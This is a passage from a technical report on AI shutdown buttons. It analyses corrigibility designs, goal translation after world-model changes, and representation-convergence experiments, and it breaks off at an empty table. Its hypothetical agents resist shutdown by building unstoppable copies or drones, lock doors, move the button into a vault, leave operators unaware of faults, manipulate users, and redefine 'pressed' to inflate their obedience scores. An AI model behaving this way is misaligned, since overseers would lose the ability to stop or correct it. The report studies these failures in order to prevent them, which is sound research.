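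Wentworth replied that the commenter seemed to be using ordinary conditioning, and the commenter agreed. The objection relies on conditioning in the same way the mechanical arm example in *Corrigibility* does.

### Bets and a vault

The same commenter then raised two objections that do() does not answer. The subagents can't give a coherent probability of a press, since one assigns it 0 and the other 1. They also have no reason to let people reach the button.

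The first of these is why the subagents see value in the worthless ticket on W and C described earlier. If the supposition were moved to the wish, they would see that the ticket is worthless, since the contact would again follow the wish. But they would then make the same mistake about what causes the wish. Suppose the operator wants the machine off on exactly the days when it starts to smoke, which are 9% of all days. Under do(W = 1), one subagent gives a 91% chance to a day with the wish but no smoke, and under do(W = 0), the other gives a 9% chance to a day with smoke but no wish. A ticket that pays when the smoke and the wish disagree would never pay, but they would value it at 0.91 and 0.09, just as before.

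| Variable supposed | Link the agent ignores | Parts it has reason to protect |
|---|---|---|
| R | From the contact to the register | Only what comes after the register |
| C | From the operator to the contact | The wire and the register |
| W | From events to the operator's wish | Her access to the button, the button, the wire and the register |

One commenter suspected that such mistakes violate the original problem, which asked for an agent that did not have to act on false beliefs. Another found it odd that the subagents must keep planning in worlds that contradict what they see. The reply was that any agent that reasons by intervention does this to some extent, because do() is part of how it plans and not an ordinary belief. This explains the oddity, but an outsider would still profit from selling tickets.

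The commenter illustrated the second objection with a vault. The button matters a great deal to both subagents, which expect it to move, or stay still, by itself. They don't mind people pressing it, but they object to people cutting its wires or standing between it and the camera. Both would like the button to be in a high-security vault, surrounded by sensors, with no people inside.

In the button example, suppose that such a vault would prevent every fault in the wire and the register. As before, the register decides which subagent controls the machine. Under do(C = 0), the work subagent's chance of control rises from 98.9% to 100%, and under do(C = 1), the shutdown subagent's rises from 88.9% to 100%, so both subagents approve of the vault. But the proportion of real days with a genuine press falls from 9% to zero.

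If the subagents supposed that the operator wants the machine off, rather than that the button is pressed, the shutdown subagent would veto the vault. The operator in that scenario couldn't reach the button, so the shutdown subagent's chance of control would fall from 88.9% to zero.

### Supposing that a person tries to press

*Stop button*, a post on an online forum, proposes a design in which the supposition is about what a person does. The agent receives credit if the button is pressed and the agent shuts down in an imagined world where a person tries to press it. It also receives credit for succeeding at its ordinary work in an imagined world where nobody tries. The attempt comes between W and C in the causal chain, after the operator has decided to press the button but before the contact closes. The cleaner who leans on the button would not count, because she isn't trying to press it.

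This agent has no reason to talk anyone into or out of pressing the button, since it treats whether anyone tries as something it cannot influence. It also avoids pressing the button itself without being asked, because that would end its work in the world where nobody tries. Unlike the two subagents that suppose C, it has a reason to keep the button within reach, because it loses credit when an attempt fails. In the post's example, grateful people decide to destroy the button, and the agent would score better by explaining why they should keep it.

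A commenter asked whether the agent would distinguish a real wish to shut it down from a supposed one. If it started preparing to kill everybody, people would want to shut it down, and it might lock the doors on the grounds that their wish had an ordinary cause rather than being imposed from outside. The reply was that the agent learns its policy from simulated histories in which people do or don't try to stop it. If these include attempts that follow alarming behaviour, the agent can't safely treat a real attempt as a different kind of event, and a policy of locking the doors will score badly. This seems a fair answer, provided that the simulated people behave enough like real ones.

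The post admits several faults in this definition. A person who wants to press the button may trip on the way, so the agent does better by watching people closely for signs that they want to press it and then pressing it for them. It would also do this if someone had brainwashed them into wanting a shutdown. It would try to keep people alive so that they could attempt to press the button, but possibly in terrible conditions. The definition is also unclear about whose attempts count. If any human can stop the agent, it needs everyone's consent to keep working.

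Delegation is a more serious problem. The agent could shut down on request after sending out drones that continue its work, and the post's own table gives this outcome the highest score on both counts. The commenter pointed out that the agent benefits from building an unconnected copy of itself, because it can then satisfy the shutdown condition while the copy keeps running.

This all assumes that the designers can find a variable for a person's wish or attempt and replace its normal causes. The post suggests training one model of physics and another of people, connected only through people's bodies, and replacing the model of people when a supposition requires it. Another commenter noted that the approach is progress only if "the human wants to press the button" is easier to specify than other things humans want. That is plausible, especially for a deliberate movement of the hand, but nobody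 in the discussion showed it.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, also build their definitions around the person's decision, but they add a condition on how she makes it. In their model, an AI system acts, a human decides whether to request shutdown, the system acts again, and then the system and any helpers it has built either shut down or don't. They call a system *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

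- **Obedience:** under an intervention that makes the human request shutdown, the system and its helpers shut down with probability 1.
- **Vigilance:** the system ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, on her information, carrying on has lower expected utility than stopping.
- **Caution:** shutting down would not leave the human with negative expected utility, where zero is a neutral level. The system therefore can't avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

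They prove that a system meeting all three gives the human non-negative expected utility. Their running example is a chatbot that gains from keeping people talking. It could manipulate a user into staying, or open a new window after she asks it to stop.

The do(request) in the definition of obedience is important because it stops a system from counting as obedient if it locks the button in a vault. If the definition covered only requests that people actually make, that system would count as obedient, because it would never have a request to disobey.

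Under this definition, whether a machine passes the test also depends on where the request begins. In the button example, if the request is the push that closes the contact, the machine shuts down after only 89% of requests. It fails because the wire is unreliable, even if the agent is perfectly willing to shut down. If an engineer defined the request as the register's reading, the same machine would pass with 100%, even though it would still miss about one in nine real presses.

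Vigilance covers what a supposition about the request leaves out. Carey and Everitt compare two older designs. An agent using *utility indifference*, the method with the mechanical arm, plans its early actions conditional on no shutdown request, so it may build helpers that nobody can stop. *Causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, adds the value of working under do(no request) to the value of shutting down under do(request). This design is close to the two-part agent, but with a sum instead of bargaining and vetoes. An agent using it prepares for both possibilities, so it avoids building helpers that would make obedience impossible.

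However, a causally indifferent system has no reason to keep the human informed. If the machine starts smoking where the operator can't see it, telling her would change only whether she presses the button, and the system plans as if it can't affect that. It may therefore leave her unaware of the smoke, even though it would obey if she pressed the button. Carey and Everitt can prove that such a system is shutdown instructable only by assuming, among other things, that the human will remain vigilant when the system is indifferent.

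Carey and Everitt also consider systems that act on what the human wants rather than what she requests. One version of the chatbot manipulates its user, works out her real preferences and does the opposite of what she tells it. It shuts down whenever it should. In the button example, it goes by W and ignores C. But if the user comes to care only about having her instructions followed, this chatbot serves her badly, because it disobeys all of them. They prove that a system stays at least as good as shutdown through all such changes of mind, so long as the human remains vigilant, if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. This is a good reason to make the button respond to requests even when the agent is good at guessing what the human wants.

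Carey and Everitt's own algorithm pursues a task subject to the three conditions, and it yields a shutdown instructable system whenever one is possible. But vigilance and caution are defined by the human's true utility function, and if the designers could write that down, they would have much less need for a button. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human or penalising actions that are hard to reverse.

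Obedience requires the system to understand what shutting down is, although it doesn't depend on her values. Pulling the plug is enough for a simple machine. Doing the same to a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and it would achieve little if the system had already handed its work to others.

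## What happens to a goal when the model behind it is replaced

An agent that keeps learning may eventually replace its world model. Suppose it starts with a crude model in which the button is either pressed or unpressed and the register shows which. After years of observations that this model can't always explain, the agent adopts a better one, with a contact, a wire that sometimes breaks and a register that sometimes gives a false signal. Its instruction still mentions "pressed", but no state in the new model has that name.

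The problem would not arise if the goal referred only to sensor readings, because these stay the same whatever model the agent uses to predict them. For example, AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, maximises the numbers that arrive through a reward channel. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people care about changes in the world, the reward only stands in for those changes, and the agent may manipulate whatever supplies the reward. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes an agent that is rewarded for smiling faces on its video input and could get the reward by putting a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera. Soares doubts that better sensors would solve this, since such an agent does what people want only if that is the easiest way to get the reward.

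So the goal has to refer to the world through the agent's model of it, and it needs a translation when the model changes.

### A map from new states to old ones

De Blanc works with models that have a finite number of hidden states. In the old model, O0, a table T0x gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another when the agent takes action x, and a table A0 gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. T1x and A1 do the same for the new model, O1.

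The goal is a utility function U on the states of the old model, O0. De Blanc's method looks for a probabilistic map φ from new states to old ones. For example, φ might send a new state to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3. The new utility function, U∘φ, gives each new state the average utility of the old states it maps to, weighted by probability. If the two old states in the example have utilities 10 and 0, the new state has utility 7.

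The method also needs a map in the other direction, called φ⁻¹, although it may not be an exact inverse. A good pair of maps lets each model simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, for example, the agent can translate its state into the old model, make the prediction there and translate the result back. This gives four requirements:

- φ⁻¹ T0x φ should be close to T1x for every action, so that the old model can simulate the new one.
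- φ T1x φ⁻¹ should be close to T0x for every action, so that the new model can simulate the old one.
- A0 φ should be close to A1, so that a new state and its old counterpart predict the same sensor readings.
- A1 φ⁻¹ should be close to A0, for the same reason in the other direction.

The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q), which is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all outcomes. It is zero if Q matches P exactly, and infinite if Q rules out something that P allows. The method adds up the divergences for every starting state and chooses the two maps that minimise the total:

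Σx D(T1x ‖ φ⁻¹ T0x φ) + D(A1 ‖ A0 φ) + Σx D(T0x ‖ φ T1x φ⁻¹) + D(A0 ‖ A1 φ⁻¹)

(The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each sensor term, which doesn't fit the sizes of the tables. The terms here follow the paper's description in words.)

### The long corridor

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

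A simple program started from random maps and kept making small improvements. Searches of this kind can get stuck, and this one found several different solutions. The best map from ten runs was:

| Cell in the new model | Cell in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

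The translated goal is worth 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, so the goal is still the right end. This seems to be what most people would want. But the old goal cell was also the fourth from the left, and De Blanc concedes that, at a stretch, someone might want the agent to stand one step short of the end because the corridor is longer than expected.

The sensor is much of the reason this translation works. Each model has exactly one state in which the agent sees the right end, so the sensor terms strongly favour matching those two states. The sensor gives the same reading in all the cells between the ends. If the goal had been to stand in the third of the four cells, its translation would assign a value of 1 to the fourth of the five cells and about 0.5 to the middle one, and it is much harder to say whether that is right.

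De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original. This is accurate for the old model's four cells, each of which returns to itself at least 85% of the time, but it overstates the recovery for the new model's five, because the middle cell returns to itself only 28% of the time.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models. It also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and possible actions. In the forum thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader thought that any specific algorithm was premature because upgrading an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems. Another asked why the paper used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives different results depending on which distribution comes first. The formula partly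 avoids this problem because it compares the models in both directions, so swapping the two leaves the total unchanged.

A blogger objected that the agent shouldn't have to construct the map from scratch, because the evidence for a new model usually suggests a map as well. Special relativity, for example, limited the range of possible velocities, but it also described how to combine velocities within the new range and how to work them out from accelerations. The objection seems right for the button too. An agent that learns about the wire by watching an engineer mend it will also learn that people had been pressing the button all along and that the signal had failed to arrive. De Blanc's method uses only the two finished models, so it ignores how the agent got from one to the other.

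### The same method applied to the button

The following calculation is new and uses the invented probabilities from the original table of days. The old model has two states, "pressed" and "unpressed", and the only sensor is the register, which always shows the old model's true state. The new model has four states, one for each combination of the contact (C) and the register (R). Days are independent, and for now the agent's actions don't affect the button.

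On a day when someone has closed the contact but the wire is broken, the new model predicts with certainty that the register will read "unpressed". If φ maps this day to "pressed", the divergence is infinite, because the old model then predicts the opposite reading with certainty, whereas mapping it to "unpressed" gives a divergence of zero. For the same reason, φ has to map a day with a false signal to "pressed". φ therefore matches the register's reading on every kind of day.

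The remaining terms do not change this. Let φ⁻¹ send "pressed" to a genuine press with probability 8/9 and to a false signal with probability 1/9, and send "unpressed" to a day when nothing happens with probability 90/91 and to a broken wire with probability 1/91. Both models then predict each other's days and readings exactly. The total is zero, the lowest possible value, and no other pair of maps achieves it.

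The problem may lie with the old model, which assumed a perfect register. Suppose the designers had known about faults from the start. In their old model, "pressed" stands for the contact, and the register reads "pressed" on 8 in 9 days in that state and on 1 in 91 other days. The next table gives the sensor cost of each choice, in bits.

| Kind of day in the new model | Register | Cost of mapping it to "pressed" | Cost of mapping it to "unpressed" |
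|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Unpressed | 3.17 | 0.02 |
| Genuine press | Pressed | 0.17 | 6.51 |
| Genuine press, broken wire | Unpressed | 3.17 | 0.02 |
| False signal | Pressed | 0.17 | 6.51 |

The penalty depends only on the reading, so the row for a broken wire is identical to the row for a day when nothing happens. The penalty totals 0.37 bits for a map that follows the register and 9.86 bits for one that follows the contact. The other terms can be zero for either map, so the method chooses the register, even though "pressed" in the old model meant the contact and allowed for a faulty wire.

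Letting the agent press the button itself would let it affect the contact directly. In the old model a push always leads to "pressed", while in the new one it always closes the contact but changes the register only 8 times in 9. This favours the contact, but the register map still has the lower penalty, now 0.71 bits against 9.86 for the contact map.

A camera can change the result. If the old model treats the camera as reliable and the register as faulty, mapping a broken-wire day to "unpressed" carries an infinite penalty, so the method selects the contact. If the reverse is true, it selects the register. If the old model treats both as perfectly reliable, neither of its states could produce a day on which the camera and register disagree, so every map carries an infinite penalty and the method gives no answer.

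With the register as its only sensor, then, the agent ends up with a goal about its own input, which is what de Blanc wanted to avoid. If the wire is broken, the agent may infer from its improved model that the contact is almost certainly closed, perhaps because an engineer has just mentioned the fault. It will still carry on working, because the translated instruction does not apply.

Upgrading a model by this method can also create a dangerous mismatch in the two-part agent, even if nobody made a mistake when first writing the contract. Suppose both subagents begin by taking "pressed" to mean the contact, and the shutdown subagent then upgrades its model while the work subagent keeps its old one. The shutdown subagent now takes "pressed" to mean the register, while the work subagent still takes it to mean the contact. This is the same combination that let the agent solder the register to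 zero.

### The diamond maximiser

An agent could also keep its old model's vocabulary forever. After the diamond-loving agent, Arbital describes a version of AIXI that can consider only universes made of the classical atoms of nineteenth-century physics. In each of these universes, a simple rule counts the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, so the goal is always well defined. But the real universe is not made of classical atoms, and the agent will eventually observe the results of quantum experiments.

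The agent can't conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allows that. Its simplest remaining explanation is an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside this computer. Arbital does not claim to predict what the agent would do, but there is little reason to expect the agent to make real diamonds.

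If the agent gives a universe zero probability, it behaves as if every outcome there had the same utility, because in both cases it ignores what its actions would do there. Arbital therefore describes the agent as caring only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon, which real diamonds do not contain.

An agent with more common sense would decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would keep making diamonds. Arbital calls the task of making an agent do this *utility rebinding*, which means attaching the terms of an existing goal to the variables of a new model, and says nobody has even a candidate formula for it. This slightly understates the work of de Blanc, whose formula is a candidate for small models, though the button example shows how it can go wrong. Soares calls de Blanc's work preliminary and the problem open. He expects any accurate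 model of the world to contain something that roughly corresponds to atoms, but thinks the correspondence may be complicated and have many edge cases.

According to Arbital, this problem is likely to arise well before an agent discovers new physics. A realistic agent would model the world at several levels, representing wings when it designs an aeroplane and atoms when it does chemistry. It would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered what lies beneath quarks. The same could happen with the button. An agent that only has to predict its register might drop the variable C to save memory, because R alone is enough for the prediction. An instruction about the contact would then refer to nothing in its model.

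### Which systems face which problem

In an online discussion of ontological crises, a commenter argued that an agent of the usual theoretical kind never has such a crisis. If the designers write its initial beliefs and its utility function in the same terms, it can never abandon those terms. It will either grow increasingly confused or, if its hypotheses are flexible enough, model the new facts using the old concepts. The utility function still applies, but it may no longer correspond to the world as the designers intended.

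The classical-atom agent is an example of this, so the commenter and Arbital do not disagree about what such an agent would do. De Blanc's agent is different because it replaces one model with another. The commenter also thought designers were unlikely to write an advanced agent's beliefs and goals by hand in this way.

Systems with hand-written variables fit the commenter's description. A lift controller with one variable for "emergency stop" keeps that variable whatever happens to the wiring, and it classifies every event, however strange, as either an emergency stop or not.

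De Blanc's description fits a system whose engineers attach a goal to one learned model and then replace it. Suppose they train a small classifier to detect "contact closed" from a network's activations, and the shutdown rule uses the classifier's output. If they later retrain the network, the same activations may represent something else. The engineers may not notice, because the classifier will still produce an output. The experiments on disentangled models give some reason to worry, since changing the random seed was enough to alter what a model learned.

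A language model that follows written instructions fits neither description well. It has no separate utility function to translate. The instruction is text, and the network interprets it with whatever concepts it has at the time. A commenter on the Arbital article objected to the whole problem on related grounds. If a system learned from experience what a "programmer" is, the commenter argued, it can use the same method to learn what a programmer is under a new theory of physics. More likely, its beliefs about programmers would adjust along with its beliefs about physics. The commenter thought the problem came from the diamond example, which is so simple that it tempts people to write the goal directly into a model of the world.

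*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* gives this idea some theoretical support by arguing against "reductive utility", which a reviewer describes as the view that a utility function must apply to complete universes as the best available physics describes them. On the alternative view, the agent can value an event such as "the button is pressed" directly, without first defining it in terms of particles. When its physics improved, the agent would then revise its beliefs without having to redefine the event.

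Automatic adjustment is probably the best reply to the diamond example, and it makes dramatic failures seem less likely in systems that learn their goals from language. But the agent still has to use its beliefs to decide whether the button is pressed when the contact and the register disagree. If it learned what "pressed" means only from days when they agree, automatic adjustment will still give it an answer, but that answer will depend on its initial assumptions and might differ from the operator's.

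### When the translation fails

A failed translation can still leave the agent with a goal. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, reproduces a table in which Stuart Armstrong ranks the possible results by danger. Armstrong rates the danger as low if the new utility function is so scrambled that the agent can't affect its value. He rates it highest if the new function resembles the old one with a lot of noise added, because the change would be hard for people to detect.

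Commenters disputed the low rating. One pointed out that an agent's parts may keep working after its main goal has stopped making sense. A memory manager, for instance, might continue to plan and improve its own code with nothing above it to restrain it. An agent whose goals have become meaningless also has no reason to switch itself off, because any goal of shutting down safely has become meaningless too, unless the designers provided for shutdown separately.

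The translated button instruction is worrying by Armstrong's ranking. The agent still obeys eight out of nine genuine presses, so anyone who tested the button a few times would probably conclude that it worked.

### Rescuing a goal

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* is more optimistic about people's goals. It argues that discovering what something is made of should not, by default, change how much anyone values it. In its example, people who value warmth for its own sake learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The article recommends that they value the motion as they used to value the warmth, because heat is that motion, rather than despair that heat is not a basic ingredient of the universe. Someone who preferred warm summers to cold winters would still prefer them.

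The contact is an easy case of this kind. If the agent's instruction required something when the contact was closed, it can require the same thing when two pieces of metal touch. The condition on natural latents, under which a variable survives a change of theory, would help here by guaranteeing that the new model determines the old variable.

Other cases need more thought. If people had always counted the heat of a chilli pepper and the heat of a fireplace as the same valuable warmth, they would have to decide whether both still mattered once they knew the difference. The old "pressed" similarly combines the contact and the register. One option is to replace it with both, so that the machine stops if either indicates a press. The machine would then stop on 10% of days and miss no genuine presses, but one stop every hundred days would be unnecessary. That seems a good trade-off for a dangerous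 machine, but an agent can only make it if it can detect a closed contact without the wire.

Arbital also considers values that rest on a mistaken theory. Suppose people believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that they valued the fluid itself. When they learned that caloric didn't exist, they could look for the nearest thing to it, perhaps electricity. It would be more sensible to return to their earlier liking for warmth and connect it to what heat actually is.

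The engineers who wrote the shutdown instruction may have been in a similar position. They wanted people to be able to stop the machine and believed the register always followed the button, so they wrote R = 1. De Blanc's method looks for the closest match to what they wrote, which is like looking for a substitute for caloric. An agent that went back to what they wanted would instead redefine the goal in terms of the contact or the operator's wish. But a utility function contains no record of why it was chosen, so the agent would need to get that from another source, such as the engineers' notes.

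Arbital suggests that a good rescue should look like what a person would have taken for granted if she had grown up knowing the truth. For the button, it is therefore useful to ask what the operator would have requested if she had always known about the wire, which is easy to answer when the wire is broken.

The article presents all this as advice. An agent that stopped valuing warmth would be just as consistent as one that valued moving particles, so consistency is no reason to prefer either. The argument is meant for people who are still undecided and would rather not end up caring about nothing. An artificial agent need not be undecided in this way, so if its designers want it to rescue the meaning of "pressed" when its model changes, they will have to build that tendency in.

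### Edge cases are decisions about values

A rescue may settle the ordinary cases and leave unusual ones open. Once the diamond maximiser knows about neutrons, it can distinguish carbon-14 atoms, which have two more neutrons than most carbon atoms. They form the same chemical bonds but weigh more. Arbital raises the question of whether they count as carbon when making diamonds. The old goal doesn't determine the answer, because the model behind it had no neutrons.

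The same thing happens with people's values. Someone who thinks of persons as indivisible may never have asked how much of a person a chimpanzee is. If she redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities, her definition will imply an answer, because a chimpanzee has some of these and lacks others. In choosing the definition, she is also deciding how to treat chimpanzees. Arbital notes that people bring a wide range of considerations to that question, and infers that rebinding a goal to a new model could involve equally complicated ones.

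Discussions of the subject may make it seem easier than it is. *Ontological Crises* (2018) observes that writers usually choose examples where what people would want is moderately obvious, and offers a case that its author does not know how to resolve. Another post imagines an agent that wants to maximize pleasure over time and then learns that time passes at different rates for people moving at different speeds. Depending on how it translates "time", the agent might accelerate happy people to nearly the speed of light or forbid them to move.

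A corroded contact that passes a tenth of the normal current when someone pushes the button could be the equivalent of carbon-14. The old model treated the contact as either open or closed, but an agent whose model includes currents needs a threshold for counting the button as pressed. Whoever chooses that threshold decides how hard people have to push to stop the machine, so it would be unwise to leave the choice to an agent that prefers to keep working.

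Arbital proposes separating the two tasks. A rebinding method could first make sure that ordinary carbon still counts, and identify the doubtful cases for separate treatment. This standard seems reasonable for a button too. Operators can insist that a firm push with a broken wire is a press without first settling every degree of corrosion. The calculation above is discouraging because the method failed on a case that most operators would consider ordinary.

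### Different kinds of change

Pärnpuu argues that these difficulties are of different kinds and may need different solutions. Some involve *granularity*, where the new model describes the same things in more or less detail. Others involve *context*, where the level of detail stays the same but the surroundings or the social meaning of a term changes. The table's middle column gives Pärnpuu's examples, and the last column applies them to the button.

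| Kind of change | Example | Button |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity: simple reduction | Heat becomes the motion of molecules | "Contact closed" becomes "two pieces of metal touch" |
| Granularity: multiple realizability | Different combinations of genes produce blue eyes | A spring switch and a touchscreen can both be the button |
| Granularity: incommensurability | Einstein's concept of mass replaces Newton's | A new theory of mind has no state of "wanting the machine off" |
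| Environmental context | A language program that knew only letters discovers punctuation | The agent discovers a second building with its own button |
| Social context | A gesture that is rude in one country is harmless in another | New owners change who is entitled to press the button |

Simple reduction is the easiest kind of shift to handle, because a *bridge law* links each old term to a new one. Multiple realizability is harder, because one old term corresponds to several new ones and the agent may not know all of them. Pärnpuu considers incommensurability the hardest, because two theories can fit the same observations with concepts that have no logical connection. More data will not provide a translation between them, and the agent has to understand the theories. Pärnpuu adds that real cases usually mix several kinds.

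This division is another reason to prefer the contact to the operator's wish, because most changes to the description of a switch will be of the easier kinds.

Pärnpuu also changes de Blanc's corridor to show how context can matter. The agent now sees a four-by-four grid but can still move only left and right. It can reach the right-hand side from any row. If the top row then gains a fifth cell and the agent is in the second row, it can no longer reach the cell furthest to the right. It is unclear whether "right end" should now mean that cell or the end of the agent's own row.

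For changes of environment, Pärnpuu proposes that the agent simulate its work under the old model and the new one, and keep whichever lets it achieve the original goal more often. The language program would adopt punctuation because doing so would make its texts more like those that people write. This test works only if the change does not affect the measure of success. Otherwise, Pärnpuu warns, the test may still produce results, but they will be skewed.

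If the agent scores itself by how often it stops after a button press, it gets 89% when "pressed" refers to the contact and 100% when it refers to the register. It would therefore adopt the register definition and record the higher score as an improvement in its obedience.

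## What measurements on neural networks show about shared and stable concepts

The arguments so far describe ways in which "pressed" could differ from what the operator meant, mostly using small models with invented numbers. Experiments on trained networks suggest how common such differences are. Hardly any involve a shutdown button, but several test whether two networks form the same concepts, or whether a concept stays where researchers found it in the network.

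### Do networks arrange the world in the same way?

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its *representation* of that input. Researchers can't compare two networks' lists number by number, because the fortieth number in one may have nothing to do with the fortieth in the other. But they can check whether the two networks treat the same inputs as similar. To compute the *mutual nearest-neighbour score*, they take one photograph and find, in each network, the ten others with the closest representations. If the two sets of ten share three photographs, the score for that photograph is 0.3. The score for the pair of networks is the average over all the photographs.

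*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) used this score to argue that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Among the 78 vision models it compared, those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks resembled one another more than the weaker ones did. The paper also compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more a caption's neighbours in that model matched the corresponding image's neighbours in a vision model.

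Huh and colleagues' explanation is that few representations work well for many tasks at once, and that large networks are more likely to find the best of these, helped by training's bias towards simple solutions. If that is right, two subagents with large, general world models should end up with similar concepts. They don't expect the same of narrow systems, which may do better with shortcuts suited to a single task.

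The agreement between language and vision was also modest, at 0.16 out of 1, where chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference. Their mathematical argument covers an idealised world in which every kind of observation preserves all the information about an event. The button's register loses information, since it reads "unpressed" both on a quiet day and on a day with a broken wire. Huh and colleagues suggest that when observations lose information, the information two sources share limits how far networks can agree. If one network receives only the camera data and another only the register data, the shared information is about 0.31 of the 0.44 bits of uncertainty about the contact.

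### Later tests of the claim

Similarity scores can rise for reasons unrelated to shared concepts, and Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identified two in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Some scores are above zero even for unrelated networks, and the excess grows with network width, because wider networks produce longer lists of activations. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to score high by chance. Larger networks are usually both wider and deeper, so both effects can inflate their scores.

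Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions among the images and repeating the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. The corrected score counts only agreement beyond what shuffled captions usually produce. They applied the method to 204 pairs of vision and language models. For one common score, which compares all the similarities between inputs at once, the correction lowered the correlation between the score and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks increasingly agree on which inputs are close together, but not on how close they are.

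This comparison mixes two differences, according to You, Jang and colleagues (2026) in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* The nearest-neighbour score covers only small neighbourhoods, and it ignores distances. To separate the two, they joined all the inputs with the shortest possible set of links and checked which links two networks had in common. This measures large-scale structure without requiring distances to match. Agreement on the links survived the correction and generally grew with the models' ability, but it weakened when they also required linked inputs to be equally far apart in both networks. So the shared structure extends beyond small neighbourhoods, but it mostly concerns which inputs belong together rather than how far apart they are.

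How fine that structure is depends on how many inputs the networks can choose from. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the ten neighbours came from only 1,024 pairs, so two networks might pick the same photograph because nothing more similar was available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) used a larger collection. For a photograph of a car, a vision model could then find a car in the same pose, while a language model found a caption about the same make of car. Both choices are reasonable, but they don't match. With ten neighbours, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 on 1,024 pairs to 0.008 on 15 million. Koepke and colleagues concluded that image and text models agree on broad categories but organise the details within them differently. They also found that the improvement with better language models levelled off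 among recent ones.

The difference between a closed contact and a false signal is a detail of this kind. Two networks could both group together the days when something happened to the button and still sort those days differently. The result is less worrying for two subagents that share sensors, because agreement between pairs of vision models, or pairs of language models, stayed stable as the collection grew.

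### What a similarity score shows about one variable

We can learn little about any single concept from a score that compares two whole networks. In an example made up for this report, two networks are compared on 1,000 days from the original table, using ten neighbours for each day. The first network represents the contact (C) and the second represents the register (R). The neighbours are the same in both networks for the 980 days on which C and R match, and entirely different for the other 20. The score is 0.98, which would look like nearly perfect agreement, even though the networks differ on every day with a fault.

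Two networks can also have a low score when they agree completely about whether the contact was closed. Suppose both separate the days perfectly by the state of the contact. Within each group, one network arranges the days by the weather and the other by how busy the workshop was, and the weather is unrelated to how busy the workshop was. The networks then share neighbours only by chance, and their score is about 0.02.

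*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a philosophical version of this point, arguing that without some criterion for what a representation is about, researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a genuine representation. It recommends studying how networks use their representations in particular tasks. For the button, that would mean testing the networks on days when the wire is broken instead of averaging over everything they have learned.

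### Translating without a dictionary

If two networks share enough structure, it might be possible to translate between their representations without any matched examples. Jha, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) for text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise passages so that similar passages get similar lists.

The method takes embeddings of one set of passages from the first model and of a different set from the second. It learns to convert both kinds into a common form and back. Training favours translations that look like the second model's real output, preserve the distances between passages, and can be translated back to nearly the original embeddings.

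Jha and colleagues trained the method on questions and answers from Wikipedia. They translated new embeddings of the same kind and checked whether each was closest to the right passage out of 8,192. Across twenty pairings of five models, between 82% and 100% of the translated embeddings were. A few pairs were so alike that their embeddings matched without translation, but for most pairs the untranslated embeddings did no better than chance.

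The method was much less reliable on hospital records, which it had not seen in training. For one pair of models, the proportion of correct matches fell from 84% to 1%, while the average similarity between the translated embedding and the correct one fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. Hospital records presumably resemble one another more than Wikipedia passages do, so a translated embedding can be close to the correct one and still be closer to another patient's.

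This is good evidence that a translation between learned models sometimes exists in a form simple enough to find, which the theorems on natural latents don't guarantee. It is also a reason not to test a translation only by its average performance, since a translation of "pressed" that worked well on average could still confuse a genuine press with a false signal.

### Swapping parts of learned world models

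Most of this research compares networks that process still images or text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested networks that predict the effects of an agent's actions. A fixed vision network turns camera images into numbers, and a second network, the predictor, learns how those numbers change when the agent acts. The researchers trained predictors on top of seven vision networks in five simulated tasks, including navigating a maze and moving a rope.

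Six of the vision networks were transformers, the type most language models also use. During training, the predictors built on them generally came to produce more similar sets of neighbours. The increase was clearest where the vision networks came from different families. The predictors don't seem to have simply inherited this similarity from the vision networks, because it usually fell early in training and then recovered. The predictor built on the seventh vision network, an older design called ResNet, stayed different throughout. It still reached its goal in the maze 76% of the time, slightly more often than three of the transformer-based models. Two models can therefore plan about equally well while representing the task quite differently.

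Li and colleagues then joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another. They trained only small adapters to connect the halves, and measured how often the combined model reached its goal. The predictors are built on the vision networks DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE. In the second task, a wall blocks the agent's way.

| First half | Second half | Success in the maze | Success with the wall |
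|---|---|---|---|
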